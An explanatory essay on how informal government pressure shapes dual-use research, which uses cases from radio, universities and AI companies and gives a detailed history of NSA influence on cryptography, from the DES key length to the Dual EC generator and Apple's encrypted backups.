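# How informal government pressure shapes dual-use AI research and tools

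## How an unwritten request gets its force

A government that wants to change how a technology develops can pass a law or simply ask. Officials have asked cryptographers to hold back papers, scientific journals to leave details out of virus studies, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies to restrict new models, often without the legal power to require it. Many of these requests concern dual-use technology, which can be used to help or to harm. A tool that finds flaws in software, for instance, helps both defenders and attackers of a computer network.

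A case from American radio clearly shows how an informal request gets its force. In 1971 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, published a notice about songs that promoted drug use, hinting that stations playing them might lose their licences. A few weeks later FCC staff gave broadcasters a list of 22 songs. The FCC took no other action, but stations across the country stopped playing the songs on the list. Some dropped every record by certain artists, whatever the lyrics. Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, reports that the FCC's chairman, when asked at a congressional hearing, said he would probably vote to take away the licence of a station that chose to play such a song, which helps explain why stations acted so quickly.

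### What counts as informal pressure

Informal pressure is a government's attempt to change what a developer, whether a company, a university laboratory or a single researcher, does through a request, warning or signal that the developer has no legal duty to follow. The usual term in law and politics is jawboning, which entered American politics in the early 1960s, when President John F. Kennedy pressed steel companies not to raise their prices. In *Against Jawboning*, a 2015 article about internet companies, Bambauer sorts such pressure by how much compulsion officials apply and how clearly the law authorises them to act.

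A law binds everyone it covers, and a court can punish those who break it. A formal order, such as a notice that a company now needs an export licence, binds the company it names and gives that company something definite to challenge. A developer can ignore an informal request without breaking any rule.

Advice that carries no consequence falls outside the definition too. *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (Brito, 2014) quotes law professor Tim Wu's test for distinguishing threats from advice. Under that test, a statement is a threat only if it gives "at least some warning of agency action", which excludes ordinary guidelines, studies and reports. Informal pressure is a wider category than Wu's, since officials can also promise something. But his test includes the main element of informal pressure, which is that the listener expects their answer to have consequences.

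American agencies publish a lot of guidance that is officially non-binding. For *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), Parrillo interviewed 135 people in government, industry and campaigning organisations about how this guidance works. He found that companies often face overwhelming pressure to follow it, though some feel very little, and that officials were seldom trying to get round the law in bad faith. Most of the pressure came from the structure of the regulatory schemes that Congress had set up, which the officials issuing the guidance could not change.

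Governments also combine formal and informal methods. *Governance by Shakedown* (Pollack, 2026) describes a pattern in which the US administration imposes or threatens harm under a legal pretext, then offers relief in return for concessions that have little to do with the pretext. When a formal order freezes a grant, the bargain that unfreezes it is informal pressure, even when both sides call it voluntary.

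### Who holds the levers

A request carries the most weight when the official making it can also formally harm the developer, even if the official never mentions that power. Lakier recounts that in the 1950s, American police and prosecutors sent booksellers lists of titles they disapproved of. Nearly all the booksellers complied, although the officials almost never meant to prosecute and many admitted that their judgments would not survive in court. Regulators who grant approvals are especially well placed to apply this pressure. A Cato Institute commentary compares them to a firm that uses its hold over one product to sell another, because control of a permit lets an agency obtain concessions it might have no power to demand directly. The US Commerce Department has this kind of power over AI developers because it can require a licence to export a model.

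*Life in the Law's Shadow* (Blevins, 2017) describes the choices facing a Californian farmer, John Duarte, after the Army Corps of Engineers told him to stop working a field that it considered a wetland. He could apply for a permit, which would take two years and cost $270,000, abandon his plans for the land, or carry on and risk fines of $37,500 a day if the Corps later sued and won. He had no way to get a hearing on whether the field was a wetland. Blevins, a lawyer for a foundation that campaigns for limited government, tells the story from the farmer's side, but people facing sums this large rarely wait to find out whether the agency is right.

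Agencies that award research grants can put pressure on universities because a laboratory may lose its staff and equipment within months if the money stops. Pollack counts eight leading American universities where the administration froze or threatened research funds worth billions of dollars. Columbia settled for roughly $221 million and accepted federal oversight. Harvard refused, sued and won in the district court. These disputes show how much a grant-giver can extract, but they concerned admissions, governance and alleged discrimination, so they are not evidence that officials changed what scientists publish. Funding can also serve as a reward. In October 2025 the White House offered nine universities preferential funding if they accepted a set of commitments.

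Government contracts give officials similar leverage over companies. The buyer, often a defence ministry, can withhold future business, and exclusion may frighten off other customers. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted the AI company Anthropic to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Defense Secretary designated it a "supply-chain risk", which shut it out of much defence work. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *In Jawboning Cases, There's No Getting Away from Contextual Analysis*, American courts judging whether officials have coerced a company usually note whether the company relies on the government's good opinion for future contracts.

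Security agencies can also offer knowledge. They can test a model against classified information that no company possesses, and they can choose whom to tell. An executive order of June 2026 asked AI developers, on a voluntary basis, to let the National Security Agency assess their models' hacking abilities through a classified process, and to agree with the government on "trusted partners" who would get the strongest models early. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that companies would sign up because insiders help write the rules and borrow the state's authority against smaller rivals. Within a day of the order, the law firm A&O Shearman was urging companies to approach the relevant agencies "proactively" to be well placed for trusted-partner status, though the order gave no criteria for it. A company that wants this status has good reason to go along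 with the government's other requests.

Officials can praise or blame a company without a budget or statute, as long as they have an audience. Kennedy publicly accused the steel companies of "irresponsible defiance of the public interest". A company that sells to consumers may lose customers after an attack like that, and public approval from a minister can reassure them. But the public can also side against the official. In 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, publicly threatened broadcasters over the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC suspended the show, then put it back on air after viewers and advertisers protested. Reid (2026), in *Jawbreaking and Counterboning*, concludes from the episode that legal remedies are weak even against flagrant and public threats, and that much depends on whether the target refuses to comply.

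The last channel is anticipatory compliance, in which people change their conduct to suit what they expect officials to want, before officials ask for anything. In 2025 the administration issued orders against five large law firms, suspending security clearances and directing reviews of their clients' federal contracts. Four of the firms sued, and each won. The fifth, Paul Weiss, settled within a week and pledged $40 million of free legal work. By Pollack's count, eight more firms then made agreements although no order had named them, which brought the total pledged to nearly $1 billion.

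### When a developer complies

A simple rule covers most of these cases. A developer complies when the cost of complying is less than the chance of punishment times the loss it would bring, plus any benefit of goodwill. In symbols, the developer complies when

C < p × L + G

where C is the cost of complying, p the developer's own estimate of the chance that refusal brings punishment, L the loss if it does, and G the value of the government's goodwill.

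Lakier's comparison of radio with steel shows why C matters. A station that stops playing 22 songs loses almost nothing, because listeners will hear other songs and advertisers will still pay. A steel company that holds down its prices gives up profit on every tonne. The steel companies gave in to Kennedy, but within a year all of them had raised their prices and kept them up. An AI developer may face either kind of request. It loses little by leaving a paragraph out of a technical report, but postponing a flagship model while competitors release theirs can be very expensive.

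The loss L includes more than a fine. Parrillo's 2019 study separates the sanction for a violation from the cost of the proceedings, which a company bears even if it wins. Pollack points out that officials can freeze a contract in a day, while a court may need months to restore it. Even an unlawful punishment can therefore do enough damage for a company to fear it.

The value of a regulator's goodwill is harder to measure. Parrillo (2025), in *Administrative Law as a Choice of Business Strategy*, searched court records for suits by regulated industries against American health and safety agencies. Drugmakers, airlines and nuclear plant operators hardly ever sued over safety restrictions. Each depends on one agency that will be making decisions about its business indefinitely. Coal companies depend on their regulator just as heavily but sue it often, so dependence cannot be the whole explanation.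 Parrillo argues that the industries that rarely sue also share an interest with the regulator, usually because it protects their own customers, and a public quarrel about safety would put buyers off. By the same reasoning, an AI company may be less willing to fight a request about its model's dangers than to fight over the terms of a contract.

Suppose officials ask AI developers to delay "powerful" models by a month. For one company, to use invented numbers, the delay would cost $10 million, punishment would cost $100 million, and goodwill is worth $2 million. The company has to estimate the chance that officials mean its model and the chance that, if they do, they would punish a refusal. Multiplying the two gives p, the chance that refusing leads to punishment.

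| Situation | Chance officials mean this model | Chance they punish a refusal | p × L | p × L + G | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague request, no recent punishment | 50% | 10% | $5m | $7m | Releases on time |
| Same request, after a rival loses a contract | 50% | 20% | $10m | $12m | Delays |
| Same, but with a clear limit that leaves this model out | 0% | 20% | $0 | $2m | Releases on time |

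Between the top two rows, nobody says anything new to the company. It sees a rival suffer and revises its estimate, which is enough to raise the total above $10 million. The bottom row shows the effect of vagueness. The company stops worrying once it knows that its model falls outside the limit, so unclear wording had led it to hold back a model that officials may never have had in mind. The radio stations that banned whole artists were responding to the same uncertainty.

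Vagueness can also work against officials. A company whose model was covered by the clear limit would put the first chance at 100%. Even if it put the chance of punishment at only 10%, it would comply, because $10 million plus $2 million exceeds the cost of complying. If the limit were unclear, the total would fall to $7 million and the company would release the model. An unclear standard therefore puts pressure on more developers but may weaken it for the ones officials care about most. It is most effective when developers' fear of punishment is already high. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes American AI policy in June 2026 in terms that fit this case: company-by-company interventions, few published standards, and developers who had to reckon with personalities as much as with policy.

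The rule treats a company as indifferent between a sure loss of $10 million and a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 million, but a firm that might not survive the larger loss will prefer the sure one. The chairman of Paul Weiss called the order against his firm an "existential risk". The rule also assumes that people calculate, which the legal scholar Jonathon Penney doubts. His *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after June 2013, when newspapers revealed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency. Probably few of those readers had worked out their odds of arrest. His *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022) argued that people who feel watched, and are unsure of the rules, conform to what they think others expect of them. If the same holds inside companies, some will comply even when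 refusing has the lower expected loss, and their managers may later describe the choice as simple responsibility.

### Which way the pressure pushes

Most writing on jawboning is about suppression, and officials often do want a developer to withhold something. In 2026, for example, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. But officials can also use informal pressure to push a developer to release something. Duffield (2022), in *Jawboning against Speech*, observes that such pressure can achieve nearly anything legislation can, and many things legislation cannot.

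Officials can push developers to add features. Axios reported that in June 2026 the US agency that manages federal purchasing was considering privacy and security standards for language models that process government information. A company that hopes to sell to the government has reason to start building the features such a rule would require while it is still a draft. Officials can also push a developer to remove limits, as the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to do. The same company may therefore face one department that wants a model held back and another that wants it to do more, and goodwill earned with the first may not help much with the second.

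### The argument over whether officials should do this

Scholars disagree about whether informal pressure is an abuse or a reasonable way to govern. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends it for rapidly changing industries. An agency that writes a binding rule when the facts are unclear may lock a mistake into law for years, and one that does nothing gives up public influence while the industry takes shape. A warning is quick, and officials can drop it when they learn more. Wu concedes that the case is much weaker in settled industries.

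AI in 2026 fits Wu's description about as well as any industry could. Brito replies that the choice is a false one, because an agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops or use the emergency rulemaking procedures already in American law. He returns to one of Wu's own examples, a 2004 speech in which the FCC's chairman told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms". The FCC then investigated a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls and obtained a payment of $15,000. The company admitted no wrongdoing, and courts later held that the FCC lacked the authority to impose such rules. Brito does not show that the policy was bad, but he does show that a company paid under a standard one official had announced in a speech, and that nobody tested the standard until a much larger company, Comcast, took the FCC to court.

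Lars Noah, a law professor who wrote about "administrative arm-twisting" in the 1990s, is closer to Brito's view. His later article on the US drug regulator, *Governance by the Backdoor*, explains that the tactic succeeds and escapes scrutiny because companies in heavily regulated industries believe they "cannot afford to resist agency demands", as Blevins quotes him. On that account, the speed Wu admires and the lack of review Brito dislikes have the same cause, and a warning to AI developers would no longer be quick if they could easily contest it.

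### Why successful pressure leaves few records

Much of the contact is private. AEI's *The JAWBONE Act* lists emails, private telephone calls and closed-door conversations. If the developer agrees, officials never need to issue an order, which would have created a public document. If it objects, it may struggle to challenge the request in court, because American courts generally review only an agency's "final" action and, as Blevins points out, most threats do not qualify. A company that values goodwill will not want to sue anyway, and it may prefer customers to think that a delay was its own idea.

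The cases that become public therefore tend to be ones in which somebody refused, as Anthropic did, or in which the official wanted an audience, as Carr did. Counting them will exaggerate how often developers resist. A missing record is not a sign of hidden pressure either, because a company that delays a model for its own reasons also leaves no record of a request.

The evidence about any particular request comes in four grades, from strongest to weakest:

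- A published order or document, such as the FCC's notice of 1971. It fixes what officials said in public, though not what they added by telephone.
- A request that the developer confirms. This establishes that officials asked, but the company chooses the wording, and "the government asked us to wait" may sound better than "the product was late".
- Anonymous reporting, in which journalists rely on unnamed officials or employees. Axios used such sources for its account of rivalries among the White House officials handling AI in June 2026. People who talk about a rivalry often have a side in it.
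- Inference from behaviour, where nobody reports a request and a developer changes course at a suggestive moment.

These grades rank only the evidence that officials made a request. A well-documented request may still have had little effect. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US officials sent social media companies many requests to remove or limit posts about the disease. Lakier cites the government's own court filing, which records the officials' frustration at how many requests the companies refused.

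## Cryptography since the 1970s: pressure on papers, then on products

Informal pressure in cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, is unusually well documented because the American government has declassified many of its papers and several of the people involved have talked. The record begins with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a method of scrambling data that the US government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified files and that banks soon used widely. The National Security Agency (NSA), which advised on the design, protects American communications and also reads foreign ones, so it had reasons to want good encryption and to worry about encryption it could not break.

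### The shortened key

The National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, asked industry for encryption designs in 1973 and again in 1974, and asked the NSA to help judge them. The two agencies chose an algorithm from IBM, which had started working on encryption when a bank wanted to protect messages between its cash machines and its computer.

DES encrypts data with a secret key of 56 bits, each a 0 or a 1. Someone who intercepts a message can try every key until the text makes sense, an attack called a brute-force search. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so removing one bit halves the work. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), in a history that draws on declassified documents, reports that the NSA tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and that the two settled on 56. Removing eight bits made the search 2⁸, or 256, times shorter, and a 48-bit key would have made it 256 times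 shorter again.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) gives the estimates that experts made at a workshop in 1976. One scientist argued that by 1990 somebody could build a machine for $72 million that would try all the 56-bit keys within a day. At that speed the three key lengths compare like this:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
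| 64 bits (before the NSA's request) | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 256 days |
| 56 bits (the standard) | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 day |
| 48 bits (what the NSA wanted) | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | under 6 minutes |

Most people at the workshop expected a cheaper, slower machine that would cost $10 million to $12 million and take between six months and ten years to complete a full search. A government could afford either machine, but few companies would spend that much to read a competitor's messages. The NSA seems to have wanted roughly this level of security. Admiral Bobby Inman, who became its director in 1977, told Corrigan-Gibbs decades later that the aim was to protect people and companies from competitors, but not from a country that made a dedicated effort to break the code.

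The agency's public statements gave a different impression. In a 1979 speech, Inman called it "totally false" that the NSA had tampered with DES to weaken it. *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992) published written answers in which the agency denied even attempting to weaken the standard and cited the Senate committee in support. The committee had found no tampering, but it had also found that the NSA "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". These findings are consistent only if persuading a designer to shorten a key does not count as weakening the design. The committee stressed that IBM made all the decisions itself, which is also what the record usually shows when informal pressure succeeds.

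### The S-boxes

DES passes data sixteen times through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. Everything else in the cipher is linear, so an attacker could undo it with simple algebra, and the cipher's security depends on how the designers filled in the tables. IBM would not fully explain its choices, and critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a "trap door" in the tables. At a second workshop, in 1977, IBM replied that the NSA's tests had turned up sensitive information and that the agency had asked the company not to discuss it.

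The explanation came seventeen years later, when Coppersmith (1994) disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM's designers, including himself, had known since 1974 about a powerful, then unpublished attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a few chosen bits, then follows the difference between them. The machine mixes the same secret key into both messages, so the key cancels out of the difference. If an S-box tends to turn a particular input difference into a particular output difference, the attacker can predict how the difference will travel through the cipher. Pairs of messages that behave as predicted then reveal bits of the key.

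IBM chose S-box tables that made such predictions unreliable. For any given input difference there are 32 possible pairs of inputs, and the designers let no more than eight of them produce the same output difference. A prediction about one S-box is therefore right at most a quarter of the time, and a prediction about n S-boxes at most (1/4)ⁿ of the time. The designers also connected the S-boxes so that any pattern of differences would pass through an average of at least 1.6 of them a round. An attacker has to predict about twelve rounds, or some 19 S-boxes, so the chance of success is below one in 270 billion for each pair of messages. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, the academics who published the attack on DES in the early 1990s, estimated that it would take about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's own choosing, too many for the attack to be practical.

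Coppersmith acknowledges that he was defending his own work, but anyone can check the published tables against his criteria, and outsiders had worked out several of the criteria before he listed them. After discussions with the NSA, IBM had kept quiet because describing the design would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers. IBM stayed silent until outsiders rediscovered the method around fifteen years later.

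The NSA's influence thus both weakened and strengthened the standard. It wanted a shorter key, which helped any attacker with enough money, but the Senate committee also credits it with indirectly helping with the S-boxes, which resisted more sophisticated attacks. Its request that IBM stay silent protected a valuable technique, but also fed the rumour of a trap door for as long as IBM complied.

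### A letter from a private address

In 1976 Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, and his student Whitfield Diffie published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first exchanging a key over a safe channel. The NSA accepted that they had found it without access to secret material but still regarded the technique as classified. In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that published Hellman's papers. He argued that arms export regulations covered articles on encryption, and that the society and its authors might face prosecution. Hellman's group was due to present new work at an IEEE conference in October.

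Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from the magazine *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The Senate committee concluded that he had written on his own initiative. Inside the agency, he had been arguing for using the export rules against publication, one of several ideas its officials were considering. Researchers who received copies of the letter could not tell whether he was writing on anyone's behalf but his own. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had just invented the RSA cryptosystem, which relies on how hard it is to factor a large number into primes. According to Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Rivest stopped mailing copies of their paper on the advice of MIT's lawyers.

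Hellman also asked Stanford's lawyers. In his memo he conceded that secrecy about codes had served the Allies well in the Second World War, but he argued that businesses now needed encryption and that weak commercial codes endangered the country. He had tried before not to interfere with the NSA's work, but its staff had refused to tell him which topics to avoid. Three days before the conference, John Schwartz, the university's counsel, advised that publication was lawful. Only the Arms Export Control Act might apply, and Schwartz doubted that a prosecution under it would survive a First Amendment challenge. By Hellman's account, Schwartz added that Stanford would defend him, but that if he lost, "we can't go to jail for you".

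Schwartz also recommended that Hellman speak in place of his students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig. The students were not Stanford employees, which would make it harder for the university to pay their legal bills, and a long court case could harm a student more than a tenured professor. Both wanted to give their talks anyway, but changed their minds after speaking to their families. On 10 October 1977 they stood on the stage at Cornell University while Hellman presented their work. The government took no action. Rivest and his colleagues presented their results and went back to mailing out their paper, eventually receiving 7,000 requests for it.

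Meyer's letter therefore changed who presented the work and delayed some mailings, but no one has identified any result that it suppressed. The Senate committee found no harassment of scientists, though it added that the vague regulations created uncertainty that was bad for creative work. The Justice Department eventually advised that the export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they restrained private scientists from disclosing their own ideas, but this advice came too late to help the two graduate students in October 1977.

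### Secrecy orders on two inventions

The government had much firmer powers over inventors who applied for patents. Under a 1951 law, the Patent Office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret. Such orders are a formal power rather than informal pressure, but two issued in 1978 showed how much the NSA could achieve with them once the public was watching.

In October 1977, the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist there, had designed. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, recounts that six months later Davida received a letter threatening him with two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed how the device worked. The Patent Office gave no reason, end date or way to appeal. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received a similar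 order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell.

NSA officials disagreed about the scrambler. *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021) points to an internal agency article, and a reader's comment below the post quotes the article's account of the dispute. Neither the agency's research directorate nor the one responsible for protecting American communications wanted to classify the device. It used spread spectrum, a technique that scatters a signal over many radio frequencies. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, pointed out that so many unclassified systems already used the technique that it was "too late to try to close the door". The directorate that intercepted foreign signals wanted the order, and Inman decided to "err on the side of national security".

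Both inventors protested, and newspapers took up the story. The government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978, after about two months. It lifted Nicolai's on 11 October, and Reason's *Data Privacy* quotes its explanation that the dangers were "less severe than originally perceived". The scrambler had not changed since April, but more people had heard of it. The government still uses the law often. The same comment under Schneier's post cites a Federation of American Scientists count of 5,915 secrecy orders in force at the end of the 2020 fiscal year.

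### The dispute over Adleman's grant

Most academic cryptographers depended on grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian funder of basic research. In 1977 two NSA officials visited the foundation to discuss coordination, and it agreed to send them research proposals on cryptography for comment, on the condition that it would disregard any objection that came without reasons. The Senate committee concluded a year later that the NSA had not pressed the foundation to refuse grants. The NSA may have missed its chance to object. Corrigan-Gibbs cites a complaint in an internal agency history that the proposal behind the RSA cryptosystem "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

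In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the foundation about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. The NSA believed that open publication of the likely results would harm national security, and it suggested that both men seek NSA funding instead. According to Landau, the foundation told Adleman that it could not, for national security reasons, fund part of his work, and Inman telephoned soon afterwards to offer NSA money. Adleman feared that the agency would classify whatever it paid for. He protested, and on 27 August the *New York Times* reported the dispute on its front page.

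The foundation approved his grant that December, with a new clause requiring him to show it anything that might need classifying before he published, and to wait up to 60 days for a decision. MIT objected to the wording when the foundation considered Rivest's grant, partly because it thought the clause was unnecessary, since it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to colleagues for comment. After months of negotiation, Rivest received his grant in September 1981, with wording both sides accepted.

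The NSA failed to take over either project. The clause in Adleman's grant gave the NSF the right of review and required it to refer anything that seemed to need classifying to an agency with the power to classify it. The NSA also started its own programme of unclassified research grants, which made its first award in the 1982 fiscal year. An advisory panel to the NSF worried that the NSA would dominate the field simply because the NSF had so little money. Nobody has measured whether it did. As Corrigan-Gibbs points out, funding bodies rarely have to explain why they turned a proposal down, so if the NSA quietly discouraged a grant, the result would look like any other rejection.

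### The voluntary review of 1981

Inman had meanwhile concluded that he needed some agreement with the universities. A panel of his staff gave him a choice between doing nothing, seeking a law, and asking for voluntary cooperation. He sought a law first. The draft would have let a new board restrict sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years and punished violations with prison, but it had no chance in Congress, which wanted less Pentagon control over commerce. Inman then visited researchers in California. In 1979 he said publicly that open publication was damaging the NSA's ability to gather intelligence and protect American secrets, and he invited academics to discuss what to do about it.

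The American Council on Education, an association of universities, responded by setting up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. None of them had sought clearance to see the classified evidence. The NSA also preferred a voluntary scheme, but made clear that without one it might ask Congress for legal powers. The group approved a two-year trial of voluntary review in January 1981.

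It was a system of prepublication review, in which authors show a paper to a government body before it appears. It worked as follows:

1. The NSA consulted the scientific societies, announced which research areas interested it, and invited authors to send in their manuscripts.
2. An author who agreed sent the paper to the NSA at the same time as to a journal, so that the review need not delay publication.
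3. The NSA returned the paper promptly with any changes, deletions or delays that it wanted, and explained them as far as secrecy allowed.
4. An author who disagreed could ask for a ruling from a committee of five. The NSA's director appointed two members and the president's science adviser appointed three. The agency did not have to accept the committee's advice.
5. The author and the journal then decided what to do. Neither had to comply, and neither had to take part in the first place.

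Davida was the only member of the group to vote against it. He doubted that the NSA could separate basic research from knowledge about actual code systems, and he expected a voluntary scheme to become compulsory, with the group's own report used as evidence that controls were necessary. He also argued that the public gained more from good encryption than the NSA lost. He wrote that the agency should do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others". The NSF's advisory panel agreed with him about the review, calling it "unnecessary, unprecedented" and likely to harm American research.

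The figures from the early years suggest that the NSA intervened very little. Wallerstein, writing in 1982, counted about 46 papers and reported that the agency had raised security concerns about two, which it settled with the authors. Landau gives 35 papers, also with two in which the NSA suggested "minor changes". The totals differ, but on either count the agency let at least 94% of the papers through without objection. Neither account describes the changes, so it is impossible to judge whether readers lost anything as a result.

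A low rate of objection does not prove that the scheme had little influence. Researchers who expected trouble could decline to submit or choose a safer subject, and these figures would not include them. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main society for computer scientists, encouraged authors to send their papers in but never checked whether they had. The NSA itself feared that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, would be published without its review because submission was voluntary.

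Still, the scheme lasted about ten years. Wallerstein thought cryptography suited it unusually well because the field had only a few dozen researchers, who mostly knew one another, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year, and because the reviewing agency understood the mathematics. Inman recalled that the scheme eventually "fell apart" because the uses for cryptography multiplied so rapidly. Journal editors in biology later faced similar requests in a field many times larger.

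Inman's fears for national security were largely unfounded, at least in the short run. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments took up the new methods much more slowly than he had expected, so the NSA lost less intelligence than it had projected. He also said that if he faced the decision again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could get strong encryption into use, because foreign theft of American designs had become the bigger problem. Hellman came to believe that during the dispute he had listened to his ego instead of working out what was right.

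### How Merkle's paper got out

By 1989 Ralph Merkle, one of the students who had stood silently beside Hellman at Cornell, was working for Xerox in California. He had written a paper describing two new ciphers and a related function for detecting changes to a file, all designed to run fast on ordinary computers. DES worked best on special chips that most computers lacked. Merkle criticised its 56-bit key as too short and said the designers should have published their criteria for the S-boxes.

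In *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (1989), John Gilmore, a programmer in San Francisco, wrote that Merkle had telephoned to say Xerox would not let him submit the paper to a journal. According to Gilmore, a division of Xerox sold a great deal of equipment to the NSA, and the agency had threatened to take its business elsewhere if the paper appeared. No law prohibited publication, and Gilmore called the refusal "just a 'business decision' on Xerox's part".

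Xerox had been handing out copies of the paper without conditions for several months before the NSA heard about it. Gilmore had a copy, and on the morning of 13 July he announced on Usenet, a network of discussion boards, that he would sell copies to anyone for $10. Twenty-one minutes later he posted the text. He noted that the export rules exempted published material and that Merkle had not asked him to do it.

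Gilmore's account is second-hand and he openly opposed the NSA's policy, so the evidence for the threat to Xerox's business is weaker than the evidence for the paper's release, which anyone on the network could see. If the account is right, it isolates the effect of commercial pressure, because Xerox and Gilmore held the same document under the same laws. Xerox had sales to lose and complied, while Gilmore, who wrote that he did not sell anything to the NSA, published the paper.

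### Standards, and a generator with two constants

Pressure on papers was not working well by then. Corrigan-Gibbs argues that after the quarrels of the 1970s the NSA relied more on research funding and on national standards, which it could influence out of public view. Companies hesitate to use an algorithm that the government has not approved, because it is harder to sell and less likely to work with other systems. An agency that shapes the standard can therefore influence many products without having to ask each company.

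The NSA secured a place in that process through a 1989 agreement with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the Bureau of Standards. NIST agreed to ask for the NSA's help on all matters of cryptography. The NSA insisted in its answers to Abernathy that the agreement gave it no veto. But the text, which Abernathy also published, provides for the two agencies to review security techniques jointly before anything becomes public, and forbids action on a disputed technique until they or their superiors have resolved the dispute. This let the NSA delay a standard it objected to, which may have made a veto unnecessary.

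During the 1990s the best-known fights were over formal law. Encryption software counted as a weapon under the export rules, and companies needed a licence to sell strong versions abroad. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) traces the conflict back to Meyer's letter. Federal prosecutors investigated Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, for three years and then dropped the case. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, persuaded a federal appeals court panel in 1999 that the rules violated his freedom of speech, though the court later withdrew the decision to rehear the case. The government relaxed most of the restrictions in 2000.

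With the law loosened, the NSA still had its place in the standards process. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual EC, a method for generating the random numbers from which computers make encryption keys. If an eavesdropper can predict the numbers, the strength of the cipher hardly matters. Dual EC used two fixed constants that the NSA had supplied, points on a mathematical curve called P and Q. At each step the generator multiplied its secret internal state, s, by Q to make its output and by P to make its next state. Now suppose somebody knew a number d for which P = d × Q. They could take an output and multiply it by d:

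d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

The result is the generator's next state, from which they could calculate everything it produced afterwards. The generator threw away 16 bits of each output, so they would have to test about 65,000 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time. Although working out d from P and Q is infeasible, someone could easily choose d first and derive the constants from it.

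Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out at a conference in 2007. They could not tell whether anybody held d. The generator was also much slower than its rivals, so engineers had little reason to choose it, yet it stayed in the standard for another six years. In September 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to insert weaknesses into encryption standards, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. Within days NIST advised against using Dual EC, and it later removed the generator from the standard. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) describes a contradiction in the agency's conduct during the 2000s, when it promoted an algorithm that was insecure against its own eavesdroppers while also helping to secure private communications.

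Reuters then reported, in December 2013, that the NSA had paid $10 million to the security company RSA, which Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had founded, under a contract that made Dual EC the default in a widely used software toolkit. RSA denied that it had ever entered into a contract with the intention of weakening its products, but it did not deny the payment. The report relied on unnamed sources, but RSA had certainly made Dual EC the default, and had done so before NIST approved it. Programmers who used the toolkit got Dual EC unless they changed a setting, and few would have had reason to check.

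### Apple's backups and the British order

A phone maker's choice about encryption can affect hundreds of millions of people. Apple had long encrypted iPhones so that it could not read the data on them, but it kept a key to the backups that customers stored on its servers. Police with a warrant could therefore ask Apple for those backups. In January 2020 Reuters reported, citing six people familiar with the matter, that after the FBI complained, Apple had dropped a plan to give up that key. One former employee told Reuters that Apple's lawyers had stopped the plan because the company did not want officials to accuse it of protecting criminals or to use the plan as an excuse for new laws.

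Other evidence points to an ordinary business reason. A second former employee told Reuters that Apple might have worried about customers locking themselves out of their own data. In 2018, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had told *Der Spiegel* that the company kept a key because some users lose theirs and expect help, though he expected that practice to change. Reuters said it could not establish exactly why Apple had dropped the plan.

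In December 2022 Apple launched the feature as an option called Advanced Data Protection, over the FBI's public objections. Before turning it on, customers have to set up a recovery key or name a trusted person who can help them regain access, as one would expect if lock-outs had been a real concern. But the FBI's complaint may also have contributed to the delay by determining how urgently Apple worked on the problem of lost keys. The evidence shows only that officials objected and that the feature arrived several years later than some people at Apple had planned. According to the same Reuters report, Google launched a comparable system for Android in 2018 without telling governments in advance.

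Britain used a legal order instead. In early 2025 the *Washington Post* revealed that the Home Office had secretly required Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, including those of users outside Britain. The Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 permits such orders and forbids recipients to disclose them. Rather than build the access, Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from British customers in February. It also challenged the order before the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance. In April the tribunal refused the government's request to keep the existence of the case secret.

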